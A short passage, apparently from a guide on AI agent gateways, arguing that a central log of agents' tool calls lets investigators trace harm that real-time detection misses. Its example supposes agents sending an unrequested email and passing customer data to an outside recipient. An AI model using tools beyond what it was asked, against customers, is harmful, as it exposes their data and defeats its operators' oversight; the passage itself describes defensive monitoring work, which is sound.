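Logs may be the best reason to have a gateway, even when its detection is poor. A detector has to decide within a fraction of a second, with little context, whether a call is harmful, while an investigator can decide weeks later, after a customer has complained about an email she never asked for. With a central log, the investigator can search every employee's calls for the same recipient, list the customers whose data went there and withdraw the email tool from all agents at once. Without one, someone has to collect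 records from each host and server, and some will have kept none.
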